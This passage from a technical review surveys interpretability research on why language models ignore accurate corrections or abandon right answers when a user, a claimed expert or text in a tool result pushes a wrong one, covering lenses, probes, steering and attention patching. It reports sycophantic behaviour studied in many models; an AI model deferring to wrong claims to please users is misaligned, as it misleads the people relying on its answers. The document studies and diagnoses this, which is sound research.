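The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, then

$$p^{\ell} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\operatorname{norm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\right)$$

gives a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped there. In the planet question, the experimenter could begin the model's reply with "The answer is (" and compare "A" with "B" at each layer. Without a fixed beginning, the next token might be "Sorry" or "You", and the lens would mostly show which of those was coming.

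A state can influence the answer without yet resembling any output token. "My first answer was wrong" isn't a token in the vocabulary, and even "the user prefers Jupiter" needn't look like "B" at first. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer can store a concept in whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. In Chen and colleagues' work, the attention heads that carry a user's opinion write such a signal, and the lens misses it. The lens can also show a token that doesn't become the answer, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in the middle of the network, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes.

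The tuned lens first translates each layer's state into the form that the last layer uses:

$$p_{\text{tuned}}^{\ell} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left((x^{\ell}A_{\ell} + b_{\ell})\,W_U\right)$$

Training adjusts $A_{\ell}$ and $b_{\ell}$ until the result matches the model's final output distribution on ordinary text as closely as possible. In one experiment in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), this raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36 and revealed the start of a computation six layers earlier.

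But because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, it can skip the steps before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the tuned lens does this more than the logit lens. When a model ignores a correction, the tuned lens might show "A" in the middle layers because "A" is the usual final output, even if the network briefly represented "B". *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that the tuned lens also misses signals that become an answer only after a later MLP processes them. The newer Jacobian lens avoids training on the final answer by describing a state by its estimated effect on the output, but that estimate is also a linear approximation.

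### Attention weights, probes and steering

Since attending and copying are separate operations, attention weights alone don't show what a head copies or whether it affects the answer. Models also tend to put a lot of weight on the first token, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) drops that token and rescales the rest. It uses the weights to form hypotheses, then tests those hypotheses with other tools. Earlier work labeled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but across 150 ordinary texts the head gave its highest weight to the previous token only 42% of the time. A head's attention to a correction in a few transcripts is similarly weak evidence about what it does in general.

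A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the network's state and training sets $w$ and $b$. If the probe predicts the right answer on new examples, the state contains that information in an easily readable form. Training the same probe on shuffled labels, as Chen and colleagues did, gives a baseline. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a more flexible probe might find it.

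*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared what a probe reads with what the model uses. It broke a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B into smaller features. Removing the features that the probe shared with the model's decision changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counted objects and found states that influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

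Steering moves the network's state in a chosen direction, usually by adding a vector $v$ with strength $\lambda$:

$$x^{\ell} \leftarrow x^{\ell} + \lambda v$$

A steering vector could be the average difference in activations between runs where the model accepts a correction and runs where it ignores one. If adding the vector makes the model accept new corrections, that direction can influence the behaviour, but it might do so through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, particularly at high strengths. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce states outside the network's normal range. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many showed no improvement, so a vector that has no effect in one model may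 reflect the method's limits.

### Diagnosing an ignored correction

These methods can be combined for the planet question. The failed run contains the user's correction to (B) but ends in "A", while the donor run contains a nearly identical correction and ends in "B". Both replies begin with "The answer is (", so the answer comes at the same point in each. The patch in the last row of the table replaces the residual stream at that point, in a layer before the logit lens shows either letter clearly ahead. Patching the last layer would be pointless because its state there already determines the output.

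| Test | Reading failure | Representing failure | Acting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change "(B)" to "(C)" in the failed run's feedback | State at the answer position barely changes | State changes | State changes |
| Probe that state for the rejected and the proposed answer | Near the baseline | Near the baseline, though a probe can find which letter the user mentioned | About as clear as in the donor run |
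| Copy in the donor's state | Answer becomes B | Answer becomes B | Answer stays A until later components are patched too |

Confirming a reading failure requires testing attention. In runs where corrections succeed, blocking attention from all later positions to the correction should stop the repair. Blocking it only from the final position could miss information that travels through the end of the user's turn. *Persona Following* also blocked randomly chosen heads and random stretches of text of equal length, which are useful controls, and neither removed the effect under study. In the failed run, restoring the donor's attention patterns should bring the correction back if the heads had attended to the wrong positions. If it doesn't, the heads may have copied the wrong content.

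Probes for a representing failure should be trained on conversations about other questions, with both right and wrong corrections. Otherwise a probe for "the answer is B" could succeed just by detecting that the user wrote "B". The probe should also be run on the conversation without feedback. If it detects B there as well, the model may already have encoded the information about Jupiter, and the probe doesn't show what the correction contributed.

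A failure counts as an acting failure only if the network also uses the state that the probe reads. If it does, removing that state from the donor run should make the model return to "A". Without this test, a probe result like that of Karim and colleagues can't distinguish an unused answer from information that never had a role in choosing answers.

Several results would leave the matter undecided:

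- The probe finds B in both runs, but removing it from the donor changes nothing. The network may not use that state, or other components may have compensated.
- The probe finds nothing, yet the state changes with the letter in the feedback. The correction may be missing a usable representation or have one that a linear probe can't read.
- The failed run represents B more weakly than the donor, and the donor's state restores the answer. Calling this a representing or an acting failure depends on how strong a state has to be to count as usable.
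- The diagnosis changes with the comparison prompt or the metric.

A fixed opening also removes the longer reply that helped some models repair their answers in Lee's tests. A model that normally reasons before answering may integrate or lose the correction partway through, so the tests would also have to run at positions within the reasoning.

One conversation is rarely enough to choose between the columns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for patches that restore the behaviour, removals that destroy it, the same result on new examples, and control patches from unrelated states. For the planet question, a suitable control would be the state from a successful correction on another subject where the right answer is (C). If copying in that state also produces "B", the original patch probably weakened "A" without restoring anything the user said about Jupiter.

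## What attention shows about whether a correction is read

Most of the available evidence counts against the idea that models ignore corrections because of a reading failure, in which the network barely attends to the correction. In related tasks, where a model has to obey a prohibition, pick a tool, weigh another model's argument or meet extra requirements, models often fail while attending to the relevant text about as much as when they succeed. This evidence is indirect, because few researchers have measured a model's attention to accurate corrections that it then ignored.

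### Measuring attention to a span

The usual measure adds up the weights that the critique tokens receive and averages over heads:

$$m_\ell(S) = \frac{1}{H\,|Q|}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}$$

Here $S$ is the set of critique tokens, $Q$ the set of positions that attend to them, and $H$ the number of heads in layer $\ell$. A value of 0.02 means the correction receives 2% of the attention.

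Longer spans collect more weight just by having more tokens. One remedy is to take the weight per token and compare it with an even spread over all $N$ tokens in the context:

$$r_\ell(S) = \frac{m_\ell(S)/|S|}{1/N}$$

Suppose a ten-token correction receives 2% of the attention. Then $r$, its share of attention divided by its share of tokens, is 0.4 in a 200-token conversation and 2 in a 1,000-token one. The correction looks underweighted in the short conversation and overweighted in the long one, although it receives 2% of the attention in both.

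The choice of layer can also reverse a finding. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, collected 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when it saw them alone but accepted when they were part of a writing task. Normalised attention to the false claim was about 0.6 times as high in the writing task as when the claim appeared alone in the early layers, and 2 to 2.3 times as high in the late layers. Researchers could therefore conclude that the model neglected the claim, or the opposite, depending on which layers they sampled. The normalisation may contribute to this pattern because the writing task makes the prompt longer. If it doubled the length, an unchanged weight per token would appear as a ratio of 2.

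The attention sink, a heavy weight on the first few tokens, is another complication. If the first token's share falls from 90% to 80%, the share left for the other tokens doubles, even if the model divides it the same way as before. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) handles this by resetting the weights of a response's first tokens to the average and rescaling the others.

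Averaging attention over heads can hide the heads that matter. In a layer with 32 heads, one head could move 60% of its attention onto the correction and raise the layer's average by less than two percentage points. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) disabled individual heads in a model that had been told not to mention a word. About 27% of the heads had been making the word more likely, and 30% had been making it less likely. Typically, 15 to 20 heads out of more than 1,000 accounted for at least 80% of the rise in the word's probability.

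Attention near the answer may result from a choice the model is already making, as well as influence that choice. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied heads that attend to the option letter a user has suggested. They also ran the questions without the suggestion, so that the letter appeared only in places such as the option labels. The heads still gave that letter their highest weight in 22% to 47% of the cases where the model went on to choose it, compared with 4% of the cases where the model answered correctly.

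### Instructions not to use a word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. A typical prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris". This instruction resembles feedback such as "It isn't Saturn" because both rule out a named answer, but here the model hasn't made a mistake yet. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of its sampled answers when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or above.

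Rana then compared attention in 624 failures and 1,876 successes, at the position where the answer begins. For the very likely words, the average shares were almost identical:

| Part of the prompt | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word in the instruction | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| "Do not" | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| The question | 21.1% | 21.3% |

One hypothesis was that naming a forbidden word primes the model to produce it, and that the model would then attend more to the word than to "Do not". That pattern occurred in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so its frequency in failures is not strong evidence for the hypothesis. The paper's first version did not report the rate for successes. The current version adds it, fixes errors in the logit lens and patching analyses, and reports new runs of every experiment.

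When the forbidden word was very likely, the instruction lowered its probability by 0.90 in successes and by only 0.19 in failures. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, because a model that produces the word must still have given it a high probability. In the last layer, the MLP raised the word's logit more in failures (+12.4, compared with +9.7 in successes) and attention lowered it less (−0.8, compared with −1.2). So the attention heads wrote somewhat different content into the residual stream even though their average weights barely differed. They may have copied different information from the same positions, or averaging may have hidden differences in a few important heads.

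These results also suggest that at most roughly a third of the failures were reading failures. In 27% of failures, the instruction raised the probability of the forbidden word. In another 40%, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the failure. In both groups, some information from the instruction probably reached the answer position. In the remaining third, the probability fell by at most 0.1. Some of those could be reading failures, but the result would look the same if the information reached the answer position and the model didn't turn it into a usable signal to avoid the word.

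### Choosing between tools

Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, found a closer link between attention and choice. Three open models received requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which the prompt describes several tools and the model has to call the right one. The measure was a margin between competing parts of the prompt:

$$\text{margin} = m(\text{right tool}) - \overline{m}(\text{other tools})$$

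Subtracting the average for the other tools cancels changes that affect every description equally, such as a weaker attention sink. The margin separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.893 when measured while the model was writing its call. AUROC here is the chance that a random right choice has a higher margin than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure hardly changed (0.877) when Chen excluded the tool names, which a model might attend to simply because it was writing them. The AUROC was 0.787 when the margin was measured just before the call.

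Chen also changed the attention directly. In a version of the task where the models only had to rank the tool names, they chose wrongly in 198 of 900 trials. Adding 8 to the attention scores of the right tool's description corrected 91% of these errors and turned 3% of the right choices into wrong ones. In a separate set of synthetic tasks, boosting attention to a wrong tool in a similar way made the models choose the right one far less often. Moving the right tool to the top of the prompt or listing it twice corrected less than a fifth of the errors.

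A boost of 8 multiplies a token's weight by about 3,000 before the softmax rescales all the weights. When the models wrote their calls freely, this boost cut the share of calls with the right tool name from 93% to 20%. A boost of 2 worked much better there, correcting two thirds of the wrong names and making 4% of the right ones wrong.

Yet in 80% of the 198 errors, the models already gave the right tool more attention than any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. Chen concludes that the fault lies in the "readout", where the network turns the information it has gathered into a choice. In this report's terms, that would be an acting failure.

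The evidence for a late bottleneck is weaker than it looks. Attention weights don't show what information the heads copied, and the most successful repair worked by increasing attention. Perhaps the right tool received too little extra attention compared with the others, and the heads copied too little information about it. Steering the residual stream towards the right tool fixed largely the same errors as increasing attention, which favours a late bottleneck. But Chen notes that both methods relied on knowing which tool was right, so some overlap was likely anyway.

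### Why attention tracked the choice in only one task

Rana mainly compared the total attention that each part of the prompt received, whereas the tool experiments compared the attention on rival candidates. One part's total can stay the same while the balance between candidates changes. If the user's "(B)" gets 1% of the attention in every conversation, the outcome could still depend on whether the old "(A)" gets 0.5% or 3%.

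Rana's priming measure was also a difference, but between two parts of one instruction. The model needs both "Do not" and "Paris" to comply, so they are not rival answers. More attention to a tool's description usually makes the model more likely to choose that tool, because attention heads can copy its name into the call. More attention to a forbidden word could make the model either more or less likely to say it, since some heads copy the words they attend to and others suppress them.

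Some of the gap also comes from when attention was measured. Rana measured it before the answer began, while the highest tool figure came from positions where the model was already writing its choice. For a correction, the nearest equivalent to the tool margin is attention to the user's "(B)" minus attention to the model's own "(A)", measured before the new answer starts.

### Conclusions, explanations and requirements

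Corrections often contain a conclusion and a reason for it, and a model might attend to only one of them. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where another model's argument had persuaded Qwen2.5-7B. In the final layer, each token of the conclusion received an average of 0.63% of the attention, and each token of the explanation 0.03%. When the researchers masked the tokens that stated the conclusion, the model no longer changed its answer.

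This was a single case study that sampled six layers and averaged over the heads in each. The figures are per token, so the model could have given the conclusion and the explanation almost equal attention in total. For example, a 20-token conclusion at 0.63% would receive 12.6% of the attention, and a 400-token explanation at 0.03% would receive 12%. The paper warns that attention isn't causal evidence and that masking a conclusion can remove the answer the model was being urged to adopt.

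Its larger behavioural experiment suggests that the reasoning still had an effect. Arguments succeeded 65.8% of the time when accompanied by the persuading model's reasoning, compared with 46.3% without it. Replacing the reasoning with repetitions of the conclusion raised the rate to 70.9%, and meaningless padding gave 62.3%, so length and repetition accounted for much of the benefit. But substituting a different model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%. The content of that reasoning must have affected the answer somehow, or it would have worked about as well as padding.

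More attention isn't always better. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and added requirements its solution already met, such as a writing style or a minimum number of sentences. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

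The researchers compared how much attention seven models gave to the added requirements in successful and failed answers to mathematics problems. For each attention head, they took the smallest set of tokens that received half of the attention and divided the requirements' share of that set by their share of the whole context. If requirements made up 10% of the context but 30% of the set, the score was 3. The scores, averaged over the last four layers, were higher in failed answers at most points, and the gap widened towards the end.

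Attention to the requirements may have interfered with the reasoning, as the paper suggests, but a model that had already gone wrong might also have attended to the requirements while finishing its answer. The score also misses some attention to the requirements, because a head that gives more than half its attention to the first token scores zero, however it distributes the rest. Still, the result is a reason not to treat high attention to a correction as a sign that the model is using it well.

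### Blocking and changing attention

Interventions can show whether a model needs to attend to a span to produce its answer. Gupta and colleagues used conversations in which a model gave a right answer, then abandoned it after a user challenged it. In one band of six layers, they blocked attention to both the challenge and the assistant's scripted reply to it. The share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abandoned fell from 37% to 0%, and Gemma-2-2B's fell from 36% to 1%. Blocking attention in six randomly chosen neighbouring layers had no such effect. Because the researchers blocked both parts together, the result doesn't separate the effect of the challenge from that of the reply, whose tokens may have picked up information from the challenge.

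*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes such a relay in models that answer questions about images. Blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532, because the tokens in between already contained information from the question.

Gupta and colleagues reduced attention to a user's suggestion by multiplying its attention weights by 0.1 before the softmax rescaled them. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that right suggestions had added. Attention to a suggestion therefore helps determine how much influence it has, whether or not it is right. This makes weak attention a plausible cause of some ignored corrections, but doesn't show that it is a common one.

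The clearest reading failure comes from prompt order. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), 21 models answered multiple-choice questions about a passage. If the options come before the passage, their tokens can't attend to it, because tokens can't attend to later ones. When the researchers blocked this attention in prompts where the passage came first, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. In options-first prompts, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. The original question and options can't attend to a later correction either, so restating the question after the correction might help, though this experiment didn't test that.

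There is much less evidence that models fail to read corrections they are able to attend to. The best candidates are a third of Rana's failures, in which the instruction had little effect, and roughly 10% of tool errors, in which the wrongly chosen tool received more attention than the right one, but neither involves a correction. A behavioural measure in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) could help rule out some cases, because it is zero for any model that doesn't read the error message at all. A direct test would be to patch in the attention pattern from a run in which a similar correction worked. Researchers have patched the attention patterns of heads that help decide the answer, but mostly in cases where a wrong objection succeeded.

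## How a user's objection changes the answer inside the network

Researchers have traced in most detail how a model comes to accept a user's wrong opinion, as when the user's (A) replaces the model's correct (B) in the planet question. In models with about 8 billion parameters, attention heads in the middle layers carry a reference to the user's answer into the final position. Heads a few layers later use that reference to determine which option to copy.

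### A shift in the later layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions that opened with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The named answer was always wrong, but the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of that agreement is coincidence, because the count includes questions a model would have got wrong anyway.

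Applying the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows when the user's opinion took effect. The four option logits were rescaled at each layer so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Up to about layer 10, the scores looked alike with and without the opinion. They separated around layers 16 to 19, and after that the user's answer dominated. In the runs with an opinion, the right answer never had a clear lead, so as far as the lens can show, the network did not first favor the right answer and then switch.

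They then swapped states between the two kinds of run. Copying the state from a plain run into a run with an opinion cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the opposite swap raised agreement to 47% in runs that contained no opinion. This shows that the swapped state controls the answer. They made the swap at the layer where the two runs differed most, which they report as layer 32, Llama's last layer, for this test. (Elsewhere in the paper, they put the peak near layer 23.) A swap at the last layer would give the same result whatever the earlier cause, so this test is weak evidence of where the opinion entered.

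### Registering the opinion and retrieving the answer

Chen and colleagues looked for the opinion before it becomes visible to the logit lens. They used three versions of each question. In their example, the right answer is (D) Helium:

| Prompt | What it contains | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question and four options | (D) Helium |
| Deceptive | The same, plus "I believe the answer is (B)", which is Hydrogen | (B) Hydrogen |
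| Label-swapped | No opinion, but Helium and Hydrogen trade letters | (B) Helium |

The last two runs both end in "B", so anything that matters only in the deceptive run probably has to do with the opinion.

The questions came from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering. The researchers kept those that the model still answered correctly after every swap of labels or contents, but answered differently when given at least one wrong opinion. Where several wrong options changed the answer, they used the one that influenced the model most. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a wrong opinion changed the answer to 32.8% of the questions that had passed the swaps.

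Chen and colleagues then copied the final position's state from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. Each patch removes what the other run had computed at that position so far, although later layers can add it back. In the label-swapped run, patches had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. In the deceptive run, they began to have an effect around layer 12. So from about layer 12, the final position already held something that pushed towards the user's answer, while the logit lens still showed all four options near chance. They call this first step opinion registration. The second step, answer retrieval, begins at layer 17, when an answer appears in a form the lens can detect.

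Patching individual heads separated the two steps further. From layer 17 onwards, mostly the same heads mattered in the deceptive and label-swapped runs (a correlation of 0.85), so they probably select answers whether or not a user has given an opinion. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and a small group of heads had an effect only when there was an opinion. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the four strongest of these "opinion heads" with their outputs from the plain run, the share of answers matching the user's fell from 100% (guaranteed by the selection of questions) to 13.5%.

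Patching four heads was enough only in Llama. In Mistral-7B, 18.6% of answers still matched the user's after patching ten heads. In Gemma-2-9B, 23.0% still matched after patching ten heads and 13.1% after patching twenty.

Disabling a head is a harsher test than patching it, because it also removes whatever else the head does. In Llama, disabling a single opinion head raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the prompt included a wrong opinion, and never lowered accuracy on the plain questions by more than 6 points.

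### A pointer to what the user proposed

An opinion head could carry the proposed answer or only a reference to it, such as "the option the user named". Chen and colleagues tested this with trivia questions that had no options. They inserted a head's output from one question into the model's run on an unrelated question and measured whether the first question's wrong answer became more likely. Retrieval heads raised its probability substantially, while opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. Opinion heads therefore seem to carry mostly a reference, which is of little use in a conversation that doesn't contain the answer.

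The reference doesn't depend on repeating the answer's words. When the user called hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", eight of the ten strongest attention heads were the same as when the user gave the letter. Eight of the ten also recurred with the trivia questions. None of the ten qualified as an induction head, a common type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

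Eight of the ten heads also recurred in two-turn conversations, the setting closest to a correction. In these, the model answers correctly, the user rejects the answer and proposes another, and the model switches. This comparison is less controlled than the single-turn one because the donor run stops just before the model's first answer. The two runs therefore differ in that answer, the rejection and the proposed alternative, and a head that responds to any of these could rank highly.

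Registration thus shows that the model has gone beyond reading the user's opinion. A reference that later attention heads can follow is a usable representation of what the user proposed, but it need not include anything like "my answer was wrong". A model could follow the reference to (A) without representing a fault in (B).

These heads existed before the model was trained to follow instructions. Seven of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads also ranked in the top ten in the base model, which has only learned to predict text. Their average effect was more than twice as large after instruction training (0.116, compared with 0.051), while the retrieval heads' average effect hardly changed (0.118, compared with 0.117).

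### When the user only expresses doubt

An objection that names an alternative answer affects the network differently from one that only expresses doubt. Chen and colleagues compared "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)." with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same for both, and the correlation across early heads fell to 0.27. Some heads supported the right answer when the user named an alternative but worked against it when the user only expressed doubt.

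Probing showed that several of these heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer after the pushback. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress that answer, which leaves room for another. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Patching shows that the heads' outputs hurt the correct answer, and probing shows that the answer can be decoded from those outputs. Neither shows that a head lowers the logit of the letter it encodes. The first answer is also in the conversation by this point, so a head could encode it just by copying it. A more direct test would change the first answer in the transcript and check whether the suppression moves to the new letter.

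The evidence on pushback comes from Llama and Mistral. Gemma-2-9B abandoned its answer on only 0.8% of the questions, and those 12 examples were too few to analyse.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied similar pushback in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which wrote free-form answers to questions about common misconceptions. They trained probes to distinguish replies that abandoned a right answer from replies that kept it. The best probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate. However, in the paper's sample pair, the two conversations are identical up to the model's second reply, so a probe could do well just by detecting the apology that often opens a reply abandoning the right answer.

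Steering gives better evidence that the heads matter. The researchers pushed activations away from the direction that each probe had learned, and counted how often the models still abandoned a right answer:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| A system prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
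| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The probes on MLPs and the residual stream were very accurate, but steering with them did little for Gemma and no more for Llama than steering in a random direction. In Llama's attention heads, steering in a random direction achieved about a third of the reduction that the learned direction did.

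The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole dialogue. Yet one steered reply from Gemma called the user "absolutely correct to question me" and then repeated the model's correct answer about when *Tyrannosaurus* lived.

### How a persuasive passage redirects attention

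*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traced a wrong claim through more of the network than any other study. The models read a short passage arguing for a wrong answer, then chose from four options. A matched prompt replaced the argument with a neutral sentence. Because the passage is part of the original prompt, the experiment tests persuasion before the model answers rather than correction afterward. The results followed the same pattern in four model families.

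Working backwards from the answer, the researchers first patched each head and MLP from the neutral run into the persuaded run. Only a few heads in the middle layers restored much of the right answer's probability. In Llama-3, the strongest of these "decision heads" was head 24 in layer 17. A decision head's outputs fell into four clusters, one for each option. When persuasion succeeded, the output moved from the right option's cluster to that of the option being argued for.

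The next experiment tested whether a decision head works out the answer or copies it. Each option's tokens already carried a distinct code, and the head passed on the code of whichever option it attended to. Restoring only the attention pattern of Llama-3's strongest head, without changing the content at any position, raised the right answer's probability by 42.10 points, compared with 47.28 points for restoring the head's full output. About 89% of that head's effect therefore came from where it attended.

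A single number per option largely determined that attention. If $r_q$ is the state at the final position and $r_j$ the state at the end of option $j$, the head's attention score is approximately

$$s_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_q)\; g\; (u_k \cdot r_j)$$

where $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions and $g$ is a fixed positive number. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on $u_k \cdot r_j$, which the paper calls the option-routing feature. When the researchers raised this number for an option of their choice, the models selected that option more often.

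Finally, the researchers looked for what changes the number. They replaced key words in the passage, such as "Nigeria" where that was the wrong answer, with anonymous placeholders, then swapped the attention outputs at the option tokens between the two versions. The swap made a substantial difference in only a few layers, generally several layers before the decision heads. Heads in those layers attended to the key words and nearby punctuation. When the researchers held the decision heads' attention fixed, most of the effect on the answer disappeared.

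Early attention heads detect key words and increase the value assigned to one option. The decision heads then attend to that option and copy it into the answer.

A correction can use only part of this route. The persuasive passage came before the options, so its content could affect the option tokens' vectors. A user's objection comes after the options, when those vectors can no longer change, so it can affect only $r_q$ in the formula. This term multiplies all the scores equally, so it can strengthen or weaken the head's preference but can't reorder the original options unless its sign changes. Otherwise, an objection would have to act through some part of the attention score that the formula leaves out, or through the letters in the objection itself. Chen and colleagues' pointer is at the final position, where it could act through the omitted part of the score. The copying step probably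 applies to corrections too, but the routing feature may not.

### The speaker's role and authority

The markers that show who is speaking can change how much a claim affects a model's answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly with more than 80% confidence. Then they added a "jury" of three other models, all arguing for the same wrong answer. They placed the jury's text in the user's message, in the model's own earlier turns, or in the result of a tool call.

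| How the wrong answer arrived | Persuasive arguments | Deliberately weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Jury in the user's message | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| Jury in the model's own turns | 97.75% | 93.00% |
| Jury as a tool result | 98.00% | 99.75% |

A single user who aggressively insisted on the wrong answer, with no jury, flipped the model on 44.00% of questions. These percentages are the share of questions for which the model's state at layer 25 was closer to its typical state for the wrong option than for the right one. They are not based on the model's written answers.

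The role alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between 99.75% and 44%, since the content and the number of speakers also differ. With the same persuasive arguments, moving the jury from the user's message to a tool result added about 22 points. Stating that the jury was unanimous had a larger effect. Three unnamed arguments in the user's message flipped the answers to 35.75% of the questions, and adding a sentence that all three agreed raised this to 81.00%.

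The role in which the jurors' answers appeared also changed how much agreement the model needed before it adopted an answer. When three of four jurors were wrong, the model chose the wrong answer 12.75% of the time if the jurors' answers were in the user's message, 60.25% if they were in the model's own turns and 76.75% if they were in a tool result. The model's own turns had more influence than the user's message in all four model families tested. Whether a jury had more influence than a single user was less consistent across models, and Gemma-2-9B gave way to the single user far more often.

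Kumarappan and Mujoo took states from runs without a jury and patched them into runs where the user's message contained one. Patches at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. The effect began at layer 14 and was nearly complete by layer 16, and patches from layer 18 onward restored about 97% of the lost probability. Within this window, attention accounted for the effect and MLPs added nothing measurable. Patching gave the same window when the jury was in the model's own turns. When the jury was in a tool result, only the logit lens locates the change, with the wrong answer overtaking the correct one at layers 14 to 16, slightly earlier than layer 17 for the other roles.

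The evidence is less clear on whether claims of expertise matter. Wang and colleagues found that such claims changed a model's agreement by at most 4.4 points. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen found a large effect on medical questions. They attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and accuracy fell further with each step up in seniority. On questions that each model had answered correctly without a hint, attributing the wrong answer to the physician reduced accuracy to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B.

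Joswin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict. Wang and colleagues described users by general competence and often paired them with unrelated subjects, so a beginner in statistics might give an opinion on quantum computing. Their users also stated their own expertise ("I am a professor"), which a model might discount because anyone can write it. This last reason fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' data, in which first-person opinions drew 13.6% more agreement than third-person ones, and with Kumarappan and Mujoo's results, in which the share of flips rose by about 16 points with each step as a single user went from sounding uncertain to claiming authority. The mismatch between expertise and subject seems a more likely explanation, though nobody has varied it alone.

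The opinion's position may also contribute, since Wang and colleagues put it before the question and Joswin and colleagues put it after. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) moved an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end without changing its text. All five models tested then deferred more often, by 2.6 to 9.9 points.

Despite these differences in behaviour, the layers agree closely in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

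| Study | Source of the wrong claim | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | User, before the question | Preferences separate at 16–19 |
| Chen and colleagues | User | Opinion registered from about 12, answer retrieved from 17 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three models, in the user's message | Patches take effect across 14–18 |
| Joswin and colleagues | Named expert, after the options | Wrong answer leads from 17 |

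In Gemma-2-9B, the crossover that Joswin and colleagues found at layer 28 also matches the layer where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins. This agreement is good evidence for where these models choose an option letter, but weaker evidence that every kind of pressure uses the same heads. All four studies used multiple-choice questions, so any influence on the letter has to act by the time the model chooses it.

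### Whether the right answer disappears

Joswin and colleagues argue that an expert's wrong claim erases the right answer from the network. They trained probes on runs without a hint to identify the letter of the right answer, then tested them on runs with one. Where the physician's wrong hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected by chance. More flexible, non-linear probes failed in the same way.

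But accuracy that far below chance means the probes were consistently detecting another letter, presumably the hinted one. The part of the state that normally holds the answer now held the physician's answer. The right answer could still be present in a form that appears only with a hint, which probes trained without hints would miss. Training new probes on the hinted runs would be a fairer test.

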